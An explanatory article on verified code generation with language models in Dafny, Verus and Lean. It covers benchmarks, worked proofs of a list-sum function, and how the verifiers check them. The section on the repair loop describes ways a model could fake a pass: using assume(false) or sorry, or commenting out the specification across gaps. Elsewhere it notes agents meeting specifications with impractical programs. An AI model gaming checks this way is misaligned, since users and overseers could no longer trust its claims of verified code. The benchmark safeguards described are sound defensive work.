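# Verified code generation in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and how far it depends on general coding models

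## Programs that come with a proof, and the models that write them

Verified code generation means automatically producing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A separate program, the verifier, checks the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) named the practice "vericoding" to contrast it with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in English and a model writes code that may contain bugs.

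People have written proofs of program correctness by hand for decades, slowly and at great expense. In the last few years, large language models have begun to write them too, many of them in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Success rates have climbed quickly, but they alone do not show whether the ability comes from general programming skill, training on proofs, or the software that runs the model and passes it the verifier's error messages.

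### What tests leave open

Programmers normally test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. These tests can establish correctness only for the inputs they cover. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

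Tests can run every line of a program and still miss bugs. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,006 programming-contest problems and generated about 246 correct test cases for each. Together, the tests ran 99.6% of the lines in the reference solutions. But one of the problems accepts any sorted list of up to 100,000 numbers, so a few hundred cases cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Bugs that appear only on untested inputs can remain for a long time. Bursuc and colleagues cite a security flaw in Bash, the Unix command shell, that went unnoticed for 25 years.

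The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the exception he allowed. If a function has only a finite set of inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof.

A proof of correctness has to cover the inputs nobody tested. Like a proof about all triangles, it uses only the properties that every case shares, so nobody needs to list the inputs.

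### Specification, implementation and proof

A verified program has three parts, and a function that finds the largest number in a list is enough to show all of them.

The specification consists of preconditions, which limit the inputs, and postconditions, which describe the result. Here the precondition is that the list is not empty. The postconditions are that the result appears in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. Both postconditions are needed. Without the first, for example, a program that returns the sum of the numbers' absolute values would meet the specification.

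The implementation is the code that runs. The obvious one keeps the first number, goes through the rest, and replaces the kept number whenever it finds a larger one.

The proof connects the two. For a program with a loop, its core is usually a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Here the invariant is that after the program has read *i* numbers, it holds the largest of them. This is true when *i* is 1. If it is true for some *i*, then comparing with the next number and keeping the larger makes it true for *i* + 1. When the program has read the whole list, the invariant is the same as the postcondition. The proof must also show that the loop ends, which follows because each pass leaves fewer numbers to read. A human reader can see all this at a glance, but someone generally has to write it down for a verifier, and for harder programs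 finding the right invariant can be most of the work.

*P3* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition in which a specification is a pair (*P*, *Q*) of precondition and postcondition. A solution is a program π and a certificate κ, from which the verifier can establish that for every input *x* satisfying *P*, π stops and returns a result *y* for which *Q*(*x*, *y*) holds. A test suite checks *Q*(*x*, *y*) only for a finite list of inputs. In Dafny and Verus, the certificate is a set of annotations in the code that an automatic solver uses. In Lean, it is an explicit proof that a small trusted core checks.

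The choice of program affects how hard the proof is. Li and colleagues compare two Lean versions of a maximum function that return the same answers. One is a recursion whose cases follow the structure of the list, and its proof goes through case by case. The other is shorter and uses a standard library operation that carries a running value along the list. Its proof needs an extra lemma about every possible starting value, and nothing in the specification suggests that lemma.

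### What it cost when people wrote the proofs

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, an operating system kernel (the small central part of the system). Its first full proof dates from 2009. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, design, documentation, implementation and verification took about 25 person-years in total. The proof was written in Isabelle, a proof assistant (a system in which people build a proof step by step and a small trusted core checks it). It took 200,000 lines to verify 7,500 lines of C, or roughly 27 lines of proof per line of code.

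Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began, and verifying it exposed another 144. The group thinks it could repeat the work in under 10 person-years, since the first attempt included a lot of new research and tool-building. It also compares its cost with that of high-grade security certification, which an industry rule of thumb puts at $1,000 per line of code. At that rate, a kernel of this size would cost about $8.7 million and come with less assurance. Proof looks cheap beside certification of this kind, but very little software goes through it. The proof also took far more work than the programming, at about twenty person-years compared with a little over two for writing the kernel, including the prototype.

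The work also continues after the first proof, because changing the code can break the proof. When the seL4 developers added a new single-use permission for answering calls between programs, they changed less than 5% of the code, but re-verifying the kernel took about one person-year. A company that ships changes every week could not work like that. Bursuc and colleagues say formal verification has reached only a tiny fraction of software because it takes so much human labour.

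### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Dafny is a programming language with specifications and invariants built into its grammar. Rustan Leino created it at Microsoft Research, where it first appeared in 2009. Users write programs in Dafny and compile them to languages such as C#, Java, Go or Python. Teams regularly enter it in software-verification competitions.

Andrea Lattuada, Travis Hance and colleagues published Verus, a verifier for Rust, in 2023. Rust is a mainstream language for operating systems and other low-level software. Systems researchers use Verus to prove properties of code that has to run fast, because a Verus program is Rust plus annotations that have no effect at run time.

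Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. The current version, Lean 4, is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Mathematicians use it to build Mathlib, a large shared library of machine-checked mathematics, and some companies now use it to verify software.

### Which parts the model has to write

Researchers report success rates for at least three different tasks, and the names in use do not keep them apart.

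| Task | The model receives | The model writes | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof only | Specification and finished code | Proof | The verifier accepts, and the specification and code are unchanged |
| Code and proof | Specification | Code and proof | The verifier accepts the program against that specification |
| All three | Description in English | Specification, code and proof | The verifier accepts, and tests or people judge that the specification fits the description |

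In spring 2026, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same 1,006 problems in several forms, with one attempt at each, and its success rate varied widely with the task. It wrote working Rust from the English description for 97.5% of the problems, wrote an adequate specification for 57.2%, and supplied the missing Verus proof for 13.8%. It produced the specification, code and proof together for 6.8%.

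They call the last of these tasks "end-to-end", but the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses that term as the heading for a group of benchmarks that includes the one by Bursuc and colleagues, where the model is given the specification. "Vericoding" is also used inconsistently. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes it as "generating code together with specs and proofs", but its own 77 textbook algorithms all come with specifications written by experts.

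A single benchmark can also be used for more than one task. VERINA is a set of 189 Lean problems. In 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had scored 96.8% on proof generation for these problems. In August 2026 Li and colleagues reported 77.2% on VERINA for GPT-5.5 inside their own system, with one run and up to $30 per problem, but their task required the model to write the program as well as the proof. The two scores are therefore not directly comparable.

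Writing both code and proof is not always harder than writing only the proof for the same problem. A model that writes its own program can choose one that is easy to prove, whereas in a proof-only task it must work with the code it is given. Bursuc and colleagues let their models rewrite the code between attempts for this reason. However, the program that is easy to prove may be a poor one. Li and colleagues found that agents could sometimes meet the specifications in VERINA and AlgoVeri with impractical programs, such as exponential-time ones, so they added instructions about the expected algorithm to each task. Zhao and colleagues have a second model judge whether a verified solution implements the algorithm they asked for.

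### How a model comes by its abilities

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as verified programs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good outcomes. Formal proofs suit this unusually well because the verifier can score an attempt without a human judge. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

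An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step until it finishes or runs out of budget. Building an agent does not in itself change the model's weights, but the same model can do much better or worse depending on the loop.

### Three sources of success

When a system delivers a verified program, then, there are three places to look for the cause.

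A general coding model is one that its developers trained for broad use and do not present as a prover. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine of these without further training. Such models may still have trained on proofs, but companies rarely publish what goes into their training. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that current models do worse in Lean because their Lean training is mostly mathematics, with little code verification.

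Another is training on proofs, which turns a model into a specialised prover. The last is the harness, together with its budget of money, time and attempts. The harness is the software that runs the verifier, returns its errors, searches libraries and decides what to try next. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a harness for Dafny that generates code, invariants and termination arguments and revises them using the verifier's feedback. They report a substantial gain over a GPT-5.5 baseline on 250 competition-style problems.

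To learn how much each source contributes, a researcher has to vary one and hold the others still, and a few experiments do this:

- **Harness.** Li and colleagues ran the same models with the same limits, $30 and 180 minutes per task, under different harnesses. On 108 Lean tasks drawn from real software libraries, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15 with plain Lean tools and 24 when the harness made it plan the program and the proof together. Each figure comes from a single run.
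- **Budget.** On 200 of the VeriContest problems, Xie and colleagues let GPT-5.5 see the Verus errors and correct its proof. Its proof-only score was 14.5% after one repair round and 48.5% after ten.
- **General model.** Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave ten Lean theorems to several models under the same conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried. Its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every reasoning setting from medium upwards. Ten theorems is a small sample, as they admit.

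The effect of special training is harder to isolate, because the same model must be tested with and without that training under the same harness. For most commercial models, only the developer could supply both versions.

Most headline results come from changing several things at once. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues at Asymptotic, a company that builds a verifier for Rust, reported Lean proofs for every problem in VeriContest. Five months earlier, the benchmark's creators had published a best score of 13.8% on the proof-only task. The later work used Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-5.5 and allowed up to 40 official checks instead of a single attempt, with unlimited private runs of Lean between checks. Its agents also had tools, worked examples and access to other accepted proofs, and they wrote in Lean, whereas the benchmark uses Verus.

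The Asymptotic team then tested Opus 5.5 without the Lean tooling, on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model worked in Verus, through bare calls with up to ten rounds of correction. It proved 49, including 18 on the first attempt. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the newer model and the repair rounds rather than the Lean tooling. Part of it may also be because the model saw the Verus reference proofs in training, since they had been public since May, before Opus 5.5 came out.

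## How Dafny, Verus and Lean check the same program

A function that adds up a list of integers is small enough to follow through all three systems. Given the list 3, 7, 5, it should return 15. Programmers would normally write it as a loop with a running total in Dafny and Verus, and as a recursive function in Lean.

### The loop and its invariant in Dafny

The version below adapts an example from a question-and-answer page in Dafny's documentation.

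```dafny
function Sum(xs: seq<int>): int {
  if |xs| == 0 then 0
  else Sum(xs[..|xs|-1]) + xs[|xs|-1]
}

method Total(xs: seq<int>) returns (t: int)
  ensures t == Sum(xs)
{
  t := 0;
  for i := 0 to |xs|
    invariant t == Sum(xs[..i])
  {
    assert xs[..i+1][..i] == xs[..i];
    t := t + xs[i];
  }
  assert xs[..|xs|] == xs;
}
```

`|xs|` is the length of the list and `xs[..i]` is its first `i` elements. `Sum` defines the sum used in the specification. The sum of an empty list is 0, and the sum of any other list is its last element plus the sum of the elements before it. `Total` is the program people would run, since its loop is more efficient than recursion on shorter and shorter lists. Its `ensures` line is the postcondition. `Total` needs no precondition because every list has a sum.

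The `invariant` line states that the running total equals the sum of the part read so far, which is true at every stage for the example list:

| Stage | `i` | Part read so far | `t` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | nothing | 0 |
| After one pass | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After two passes | 2 | 3, 7 | 10 |
| After three passes | 3 | 3, 7, 5 | 15 |

### From the loop to three formulas

Verifiers of this kind build on the Hoare triple, named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare. It has the form {P} S {Q}, where S is a piece of code and P and Q are conditions. The triple is valid if Q is true after S finishes whenever P was true before S started. For a loop with invariant I, lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) give three triples to check:

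- Entry: if the precondition is true, the code before the loop makes I true.
- Preservation: if I and the loop condition are both true, one pass through the body leaves I true.
- Exit: if I is true and the loop condition is false, the code after the loop makes the postcondition true.

To turn a triple into a formula, the verifier works backwards through the assignments. If a condition has to be true after `t := t + xs[i]`, then the same condition with `t + xs[i]` in place of `t` has to be true before it. The formulas that come out of this process are verification conditions. If all of them hold, the program meets its specification. For `Total` they are:

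```
entry:         0 == Sum(xs[..0])

preservation:  0 <= i < |xs|  and  t == Sum(xs[..i])
               implies  t + xs[i] == Sum(xs[..i+1])

exit:          t == Sum(xs[..|xs|])
               implies  t == Sum(xs)
```

The entry condition holds because `xs[..0]` is empty and the sum of an empty list is 0.

Preservation follows from the definition of `Sum` and the invariant. The slice `xs[..i+1]` has at least one element, so by definition its sum is the sum of `xs[..i]` plus the last element, `xs[i]`. By the invariant, the sum of `xs[..i]` is `t`, so the sum of `xs[..i+1]` is `t + xs[i]`, as the formula requires. In the example, when `i` is 1, `t` is 3 and `xs[i]` is 7, so the new sum is 10.

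The exit condition holds because a slice as long as the list is the list itself.

Dafny also generates smaller conditions. It must prove that `i` lies inside the list for every access such as `xs[i]`, and that every loop ends. In this program, both follow directly from the bounds of the `for` loop.

### How the formulas reach Z3

Dafny first translates the program into Boogie, a simpler language designed for verification. As *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny* describes, Boogie then uses Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver from Microsoft Research, to prove each assertion. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, using built-in methods for particular areas such as integer arithmetic.

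Boogie therefore gives Z3 the negation of the condition it needs to prove. For preservation, Z3 looks for values of `xs`, `i` and `t` where `i` is in range and `t` equals `Sum(xs[..i])`, but `t + xs[i]` differs from `Sum(xs[..i+1])`. If Z3 shows that there are none, the condition holds for every list.

Z3 can also find what looks like a counterexample, stop without an answer, or reach its time limit. Zhao and colleagues point out that some of this is unavoidable, since no procedure can settle every formula that can be written in such a language. Dafny rejects the program in all of these cases, so a rejection means only that Z3 found no proof, and the program may still be correct.

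Verification depends heavily on which facts Z3 has, and Dafny's guide to optimising verification lists them. Inside a loop body, they include the loop's invariants and the loop condition. After a call to another method, they include that method's postconditions but not its code. Verus follows the same rule, which its tutorial illustrates with a function that multiplies its input by 8. Verus cannot prove that passing in 10 returns 80 until the author adds a postcondition that the result is 8 times the input. This rule lets a verifier check each function separately, but it requires the author to write a contract for every helper function.

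### Correct programs that Dafny rejects

Without its invariant, `Total` still returns the right answer for every list, including 15 for 3, 7, 5, but Dafny rejects it. When Dafny reaches a loop, it discards almost everything it had established about the variables the loop changes, and keeps what the invariants state. Without an invariant about `t`, the exit condition becomes the claim that any integer equals `Sum(xs)`, which Z3 can refute by setting `t` to 99.

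If the invariant is in place but the last `assert` is missing, Dafny cannot prove the exit condition, which depends on `xs[..|xs|]` being the same list as `xs`. Dafny's documentation explains that the designers deliberately left out many obvious facts like this one. There are endlessly many, and building them all in would slow proofs down and make them less stable. In some cases, using one fact would trigger another in an endless loop. The `assert` makes Z3 compare the two sequences directly, and once Z3 has shown that they are equal, it can conclude that their sums are equal. The `assert` inside the loop does the same for the slices in the preservation condition.

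The definition of `Sum` can also cause a rejection. Most people would define it as the first element plus the sum of the rest, but Dafny cannot then prove the invariant `t == Sum(xs[..i])`. On the example list, this definition computes 3 + (7 + (5 + 0)), while the loop computes ((0 + 3) + 7) + 5. The two are equal because addition is associative, but proving this for lists of any length takes induction, which SMT solvers usually cannot do unaided.

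Dafny's documentation gives three repairs. The first is to define `Sum` from the back, as in the code above, but this requires extra hints and may break other proofs that relied on the old definition. The second is to run the loop from the end of the list to the beginning. The third is to leave the program unchanged and change the invariant to `t + Sum(xs[i..]) == Sum(xs)`, which means that the total so far plus the sum of the remaining elements equals the sum of the whole list. In the example, the left side is 0 + 15, then 3 + 12, 10 + 5 and 15 + 0. Dafny needs no hints with this invariant.

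A person or model writing Dafny therefore needs an invariant that is true and that Z3 can prove still holds after each pass, using the available definitions. The original invariant met only the first condition.

### Timeouts and proofs that break after small edits

Z3 makes many arbitrary choices as it searches for a proof. Some depend on a random seed, and others on the names of definitions or the order in which they appear. Renaming a variable can therefore change the search and cause a proof that previously succeeded to fail or time out, a problem Dafny's developers call brittleness.

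Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) illustrates brittleness with a purpose-built function that adds two fractions. The example defines rational numbers in a way that solvers handle badly ("there exist integers n and m such that..."). The first version verified in Dafny 3.13.1 but failed in version 4. It also failed in 3.13.1 after the author added one line that stored `x + y` in an unused variable.

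The Dafny developers measure how close a proof is to failing by counting resource units, a tally of the work Z3 does. Unlike running time, the tally is the same on every run for a given build of Z3 on a given platform. They aim for less than about 200,000 units per definition. The first version of the fraction example took 679,000.

The author then repaired the proof in two steps:

- Two intermediate lines of algebra were enough for it to verify in version 4.3.0, at 303,000 units. But when the author used a Dafny command that repeats the check with shuffled names and a new random seed each time, two runs out of five failed.
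- Moving the algebra into three separate lemmas, each with access only to the facts it needed, brought the main function down to 243,000 units. All five runs succeeded, and the proof also verified in every version the author tried from 3.13.1 to 4.3.0.

Isolation helped because irrelevant facts give the solver more wrong paths to try. In the same article, a proof about the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n* took over a million units when two lemmas were available throughout, but about 100,000 when each lemma was available only in the branch that used it.

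Some kinds of reasoning take a lot of computation whatever the layout. Dafny's guide names multiplication of two variables, statements with many "for all" and "there exists" clauses, and conversions between integers and bit patterns. One of its examples is a proof that setting the lowest bit of a 32-bit number to zero never makes the number larger. Dafny proves this easily when it treats the number as a bit pattern throughout. If the number starts as an integer and the comparison is between bit patterns, the proof takes about seven times the resources. If the comparison is between integers, Dafny cannot prove it at all.

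A timeout also gives the author less information than an ordinary failure. When Z3 fails to prove a condition, Dafny reports the line and describes the condition. When the check times out, Dafny by default reports only which definition was involved. The author can tell Dafny to check each assertion separately to find the slow one. But checking them separately can change the result, because according to Dafny's documentation, the solver may do better or worse on an assertion depending on which others it has to prove at the same time.

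### The same loop in Verus

Verus also generates verification conditions and passes them to Z3, but the program is written in Rust. The version below uses `u8`, Rust's type for whole numbers from 0 to 255, because its small range makes overflow easy to see.

```rust
spec fn sum(xs: Seq<u8>) -> int
    decreases xs.len(),
{
    if xs.len() == 0 { 0 } else { sum(xs.drop_last()) + xs.last() }
}

fn total(v: &Vec<u8>) -> (t: u8)
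    requires sum(v@) <= 255,
    ensures t == sum(v@),
{
    let mut t: u8 = 0;
    let mut i: usize = 0;
    while i < v.len()
        invariant
            i <= v.len(),
            t == sum(v@.take(i as int)),
            sum(v@) <= 255,
        decreases v.len() - i,
    {
        proof {
            assert(v@.take(i + 1).drop_last() =~= v@.take(i as int));
            prefix_sum_le(v@, i + 1);
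        }
        t = t + v[i];
        i = i + 1;
    }
    assert(v@.take(i as int) =~= v@);
    t
}
```

The invariant and the two hints about slices are the same as in Dafny, but in different notation. `v` is a Rust vector in the computer's memory, and `v@` is the mathematical sequence of its contents. The operator `=~=` compares two sequences element by element. The `decreases` lines give a quantity that shrinks at every step, which Verus uses to prove that the recursion and the loop end.

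Most of this text never reaches the compiled program. Verus's tutorial describes three modes of code. A `spec` function is a mathematical definition, `proof` code establishes facts, and everything else is executable Rust. The `spec` and `proof` parts are ghost code, which exists only for verification, as do the `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` clauses. Verus erases all of it before compiling, which leaves `total` as a plain loop with two variables.

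Ghost code doesn't have to run, so it can use values that no computer could store. Its type `int` covers all the integers, whereas executable code has to use fixed-size types such as `u8`. Adding two `u8` values in ghost code produces an `int`, which cannot overflow, but the same addition in executable code can, so Verus requires a proof that it never does.

For the list 200, 100, `t` is 200 after one pass, and the next pass would make it 300, which does not fit in a `u8`. Ordinary Rust would either stop the program or wrap the result round to 44, depending on the build settings. Verus generates the condition `t + v[i] <= 255` for the addition, and if the author has left out the precondition, it reports a possible arithmetic overflow and rejects the function. Verus' *Proving Absence of Overflow* explains that Verus has this rule because overflow is a common bug and because the solver would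 otherwise have to allow for wrapped results in every later step.

The precondition `sum(v@) <= 255` shifts the duty to the caller, who now has to prove that the list is small enough. It can speak of a sum of 300 without trouble because it is ghost code. But it concerns the whole list, and the condition on the addition concerns a partial total. A further lemma has to connect the two:

```rust
proof fn prefix_sum_le(xs: Seq<u8>, k: int)
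    requires 0 <= k <= xs.len(),
    ensures sum(xs.take(k)) <= sum(xs),
    decreases xs.len() - k,
{
    if k < xs.len() {
        prefix_sum_le(xs, k + 1);
        assert(xs.take(k + 1).drop_last() =~= xs.take(k));
    } else {
        assert(xs.take(k) =~= xs);
    }
}
```

The lemma states that the first `k` elements never add up to more than the whole list. Its proof is a recursive function that uses induction. The call to itself with `k + 1` provides the induction hypothesis, and Z3 does the arithmetic for each step. The claim is true because a `u8` is never negative, and it would be false for signed numbers. For example, the list 100, 100, −100 has a total of 100, which fits in an 8-bit signed integer (−128 to 127), but the running total reaches 200 after two elements.

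Instead of proving a bound, an author can check for overflow while the program runs. Rust's `checked_add` returns either the sum or a marker that the sum did not fit, and Verus has a specification for it. For longer calculations, the Verus library provides types such as `CheckedU8`, which keep the true value in ghost code even after the stored value has overflowed. In the library's Fibonacci example, these types remove the need for a lemma like `prefix_sum_le`, but they make the program slightly slower and use slightly more memory. Dafny's ordinary `int` is unbounded, so overflow was not an issue in the Dafny version, but it would be if the author defined a type restricted to, say, 32-bit values.

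Rust makes one part of the proof easier. Each piece of data has a single owner, and other code can only borrow it. At any moment, either several borrowers can read the data or one can change it. The `&` in `&Vec<u8>` marks a read-only borrow, so the list cannot change while `total` is adding it up. The type checker enforces this before Z3 runs. In *Verus*, Lattuada, Hance and colleagues describe how these checks let Rust code handle memory safely without a garbage collector.

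The Dafny example avoids the issue by using a sequence, a value that never changes. If it used an array and wrote to it inside the loop, Dafny would discard its facts about the array's contents, even if the write put back the same number. The author would then have to restate those facts as an invariant.

In exchange, a Verus author has to satisfy Rust's compiler as well as the verifier, and convert between machine and mathematical integers by hand, as in `i as int`. Zhao and colleagues show a search through a sorted list in all three languages. One step of the proof must show that every element from the current position onwards is at least as large as the target. Dafny needs only one `assert` for this, while the Verus version converts two machine integers, states the fact for an arbitrary position, then spells out the comparison that follows from the list being sorted.

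### Lean: a theorem about a recursive function

A Lean program is a mathematical function, and the specification is a theorem about it. The usual way to add up a list efficiently is to pass the running total along as an extra argument, called an accumulator:

```lean
def sumList : List Int → Int
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => x + sumList xs

def sumAcc : List Int → Int → Int
  | [],      acc => acc
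  | x :: xs, acc => sumAcc xs (acc + x)

def total (xs : List Int) : Int := sumAcc xs 0
```

The notation `x :: xs` means a list whose first element is `x` and whose remaining elements are `xs`. `sumList` is the specification, defined from the front of the list, and `sumAcc` is the program. On the example, `sumAcc` starts with an accumulator of 0 and the list 3, 7, 5. The accumulator becomes 3 with 7, 5 still to read, then 10 with 5 left, then 15 with the list empty, so the function returns 15. Lean's `Int` has no upper or lower limit, so the sum cannot overflow. The type of natural numbers, `Nat`, has no upper limit either, but according to Lean's *Natural numbers*, subtraction on it stops at zero, so 5 − 10 is 0. An author who picks the wrong type can therefore state a theorem that doesn't mean what they intended.

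The theorem to prove is that `sumAcc xs 0 = sumList xs` for every list `xs`. The natural method is induction on the list. The author proves the claim for the empty list, and then proves it for a list `x :: xs` on the assumption (the induction hypothesis) that it is true for the shorter list `xs`. The empty list is immediate. For the other case, once the author has unfolded the definitions, Lean displays this:

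```
ih : sumAcc xs 0 = sumList xs
⊢ sumAcc xs (0 + x) = x + sumList xs
```

This display is the goal state. The lines above the `⊢` sign are the available facts, and the line after it is what remains to be proved. The proof is stuck because the hypothesis `ih` covers only an accumulator of 0, but after one step the accumulator is `x`. In the example, the goal is to show that adding up 7, 5 with an accumulator of 3 gives 15. The hypothesis gives only the fact that adding them up with an accumulator of 0 gives 12, and nothing available connects the two.

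The way out is to prove a more general claim, one that covers every accumulator:

```lean
theorem sumAcc_eq (xs : List Int) (acc : Int) :
    sumAcc xs acc = acc + sumList xs := by
  induction xs generalizing acc with
  | nil => simp [sumAcc, sumList]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    simp only [sumAcc, sumList]
    rw [ih]
    omega

theorem total_correct (xs : List Int) : total xs = sumList xs := by
  simp [total, sumAcc_eq]
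```

The induction hypothesis now has the form `∀ acc, sumAcc xs acc = acc + sumList xs`, where `∀` means "for all". The proof can therefore use it with `acc + x` in place of `acc`. That turns the goal into `acc + x + sumList xs = acc + (x + sumList xs)`, which is simple arithmetic. Without `generalizing acc`, Lean would keep the accumulator fixed throughout the induction, and the proof would get stuck in the same place even though the theorem is general enough.

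The general claim, like the second Dafny invariant, is that the total so far plus the sum of what remains equals the final answer. In Dafny, the programmer writes this as a loop annotation and Z3 completes the proof, while in Lean the programmer has to see that the obvious theorem is too weak to prove by induction and find a stronger one. The library version of the maximum function that Li and colleagues described needed a similar lemma covering every possible starting value.

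The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that change the goal state:

- `induction` splits the goal into one case for the empty list and one for longer lists.
- `simp` simplifies the goal, here by unfolding definitions.
- `rw` replaces one side of an equation by the other.
- `omega` settles linear arithmetic on integers.

After each tactic, Lean shows the new goal state, and the proof's author chooses the next tactic. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a search. A legal tactic can still lead to an unprovable goal, and the author may also cite a lemma that is not in the library.

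The author can move some of this work into the program. In Zhao and colleagues' list search, the Lean function returns the position it found together with a proof that the position is right, so the program has to prove facts along the way. The final theorem then takes only four tactics, which unpack the result and extract the proof.

### The kernel and newer automation

In Lean, a statement is a type in the programming-language sense, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Tactics are programs that construct such a value. When a script finishes, Lean passes the value to the kernel, a small program that checks it against the basic rules of Lean's logic. A bug in a tactic such as `simp` or `omega` can make a proof fail, but if the bug produced a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it. The kernel check is the main difference in trust between the systems, because Dafny and Verus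 accept the answer of Z3, a very large program in which, as Zhao and colleagues note, researchers have found serious bugs.

Writing every proof step by hand is laborious, so Lean's developers have been adding automation whose proofs the kernel still checks. Lean's reference manual now has a chapter on each of two such tactics, `grind` and `mvcgen`. Like an SMT solver, `grind` collects the known facts, groups expressions that must be equal, applies lemmas whose patterns match, and splits into cases where necessary. Unlike Z3 as Dafny and Verus use it, `grind` has to produce a proof that the kernel can check.

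`mvcgen` brings the method of Dafny and Verus to Lean. Lean also allows programs that look like ordinary loops:

```lean
def totalLoop (xs : List Int) : Int := Id.run do
  let mut t : Int := 0
  for x in xs do
    t := t + x
  return t
```

The author states a Hoare triple for such a program and supplies an invariant, here that `t` equals the sum of the elements already read. `mvcgen` then generates the verification conditions as Lean goals, which the author proves with `grind` or other tactics. This is close to what a Dafny author does, except that a formula the automation cannot settle remains as a goal that the author can work on by hand.

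### What each system asks for

The three systems differ in how much of the proof a model must write and in what feedback it gets after a failed attempt. Zhao and colleagues gave models the same problems in all three languages and measured the highest success rates in Dafny. With all three, a person still has to decide whether the specification describes the right behaviour.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
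|---|---|---|---|
| What the model must supply | Program, loop invariants, and hints or lemmas where Z3 finds no proof | The same, plus bounds that rule out overflow, conversions between integer types, and code that passes Rust's ownership checks | Program, theorems general enough for induction, and a tactic script; for loops with `mvcgen`, invariants |
| Feedback after a failure | The line and the condition without a proof; after a timeout, by default only the definition | Rust's syntax, type and borrowing errors, and the line and condition without a proof | The goal state where a tactic failed, and errors for lemmas that do not exist |
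| What people must trust | Dafny's translation to Boogie, Boogie, Z3 and the compiler | Verus' translation, Z3, the Rust compiler, and any function the author has exempted from checking | The kernel and any axioms in use, and the compiler when the program runs |

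## General coding models working from the verifier's error messages

The simplest way to get a verified program from a general coding model is to ask for one, run the verifier on the answer, and send any errors back to the model. This needs only a short script and no extra training, so the results come fairly close to showing what general models can do on their own.

### The loop

Bursuc and colleagues set the procedure out as an algorithm. It takes a language, a specification, a model, some prompt templates and a limit of *k* attempts. In outline:

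```
prompt := instructions + task file with marked gaps
repeat up to k times:
    answer  := the model's text for each gap
    file    := original task file with the answer in the gaps
    check 1 := search the answer for forbidden shortcuts
    check 2 := run Dafny, Verus or Lean on the file
    if both checks pass: stop (success)
    prompt  := instructions + task file + failed file + errors
stop (failure)
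```

The task file holds the definitions, the specification, and gaps for the program, its proof and any helper lemmas. The model returns only the text for the gaps, and the script inserts it into a clean copy of the file, so the model cannot pass by making the specification easier. After a failure, the next prompt includes the failed file, the error messages, and an instruction to fix syntax and type errors first.

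Suppose a model's first answer for the `Total` method in the previous section has the right loop and invariant but lacks the last `assert`. Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition and gives the line number. A model that knows how Dafny treats sequences can add the missing `assert` in the next round. If Dafny cannot prove the invariant, the error message helps less, because the model still has to work out whether the invariant is false, too weak, or true but in need of a hint.

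The script has to search for shortcuts because all three languages have commands, used while a proof is unfinished, that switch off checking for part of it. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` makes the solver accept a statement without proof, so any claim can be proved after `assume(false)`. Lean has `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Xie and colleagues ran Verus with an option that forbids such commands. Bursuc and colleagues also prepared for a subtler trick, in which a model opens a comment in one gap and closes it in a later one, so that the specification in between becomes part of the comment. They found that none of their models did this. They also read a random sample of successful answers and found no cheating that the script had missed, although roughly a quarter of the specifications in the sample were too weak or badly translated.

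### Success rates on the vericoding benchmark

In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published what was then the largest collection of such tasks and ran this loop on it. The collection has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They took these from programming exercises, the documentation of the numerical library NumPy and older verification benchmarks, and used language models to translate many of them from one language to another. After compiling and checking the files, they kept 10,868. The scores here come from the 2025 preprint, not the 2026 journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

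Nine general models each had to write both code and proof, with one attempt per task and four repair rounds, or nine repair rounds for a small set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. The abstract gives success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These rates count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.2% | 26.8% |
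| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| Weakest model (DeepSeek V3.1) | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |

On most tasks the union had up to 45 answers, compared with five for a single model. Some of the difference may come from the models' different strengths, and some from the extra tries. Bursuc and colleagues did not rerun a model from scratch on the same task, so their data cannot separate the two. But another experiment suggests that extra tries matter a lot. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, ten times on 77 Dafny problems. Counting everything Dafny accepted, it solved 21% of the problems in an average run and 44% in at least one run. The middle row of the table is the relevant one for someone who plans to use one model with five attempts.

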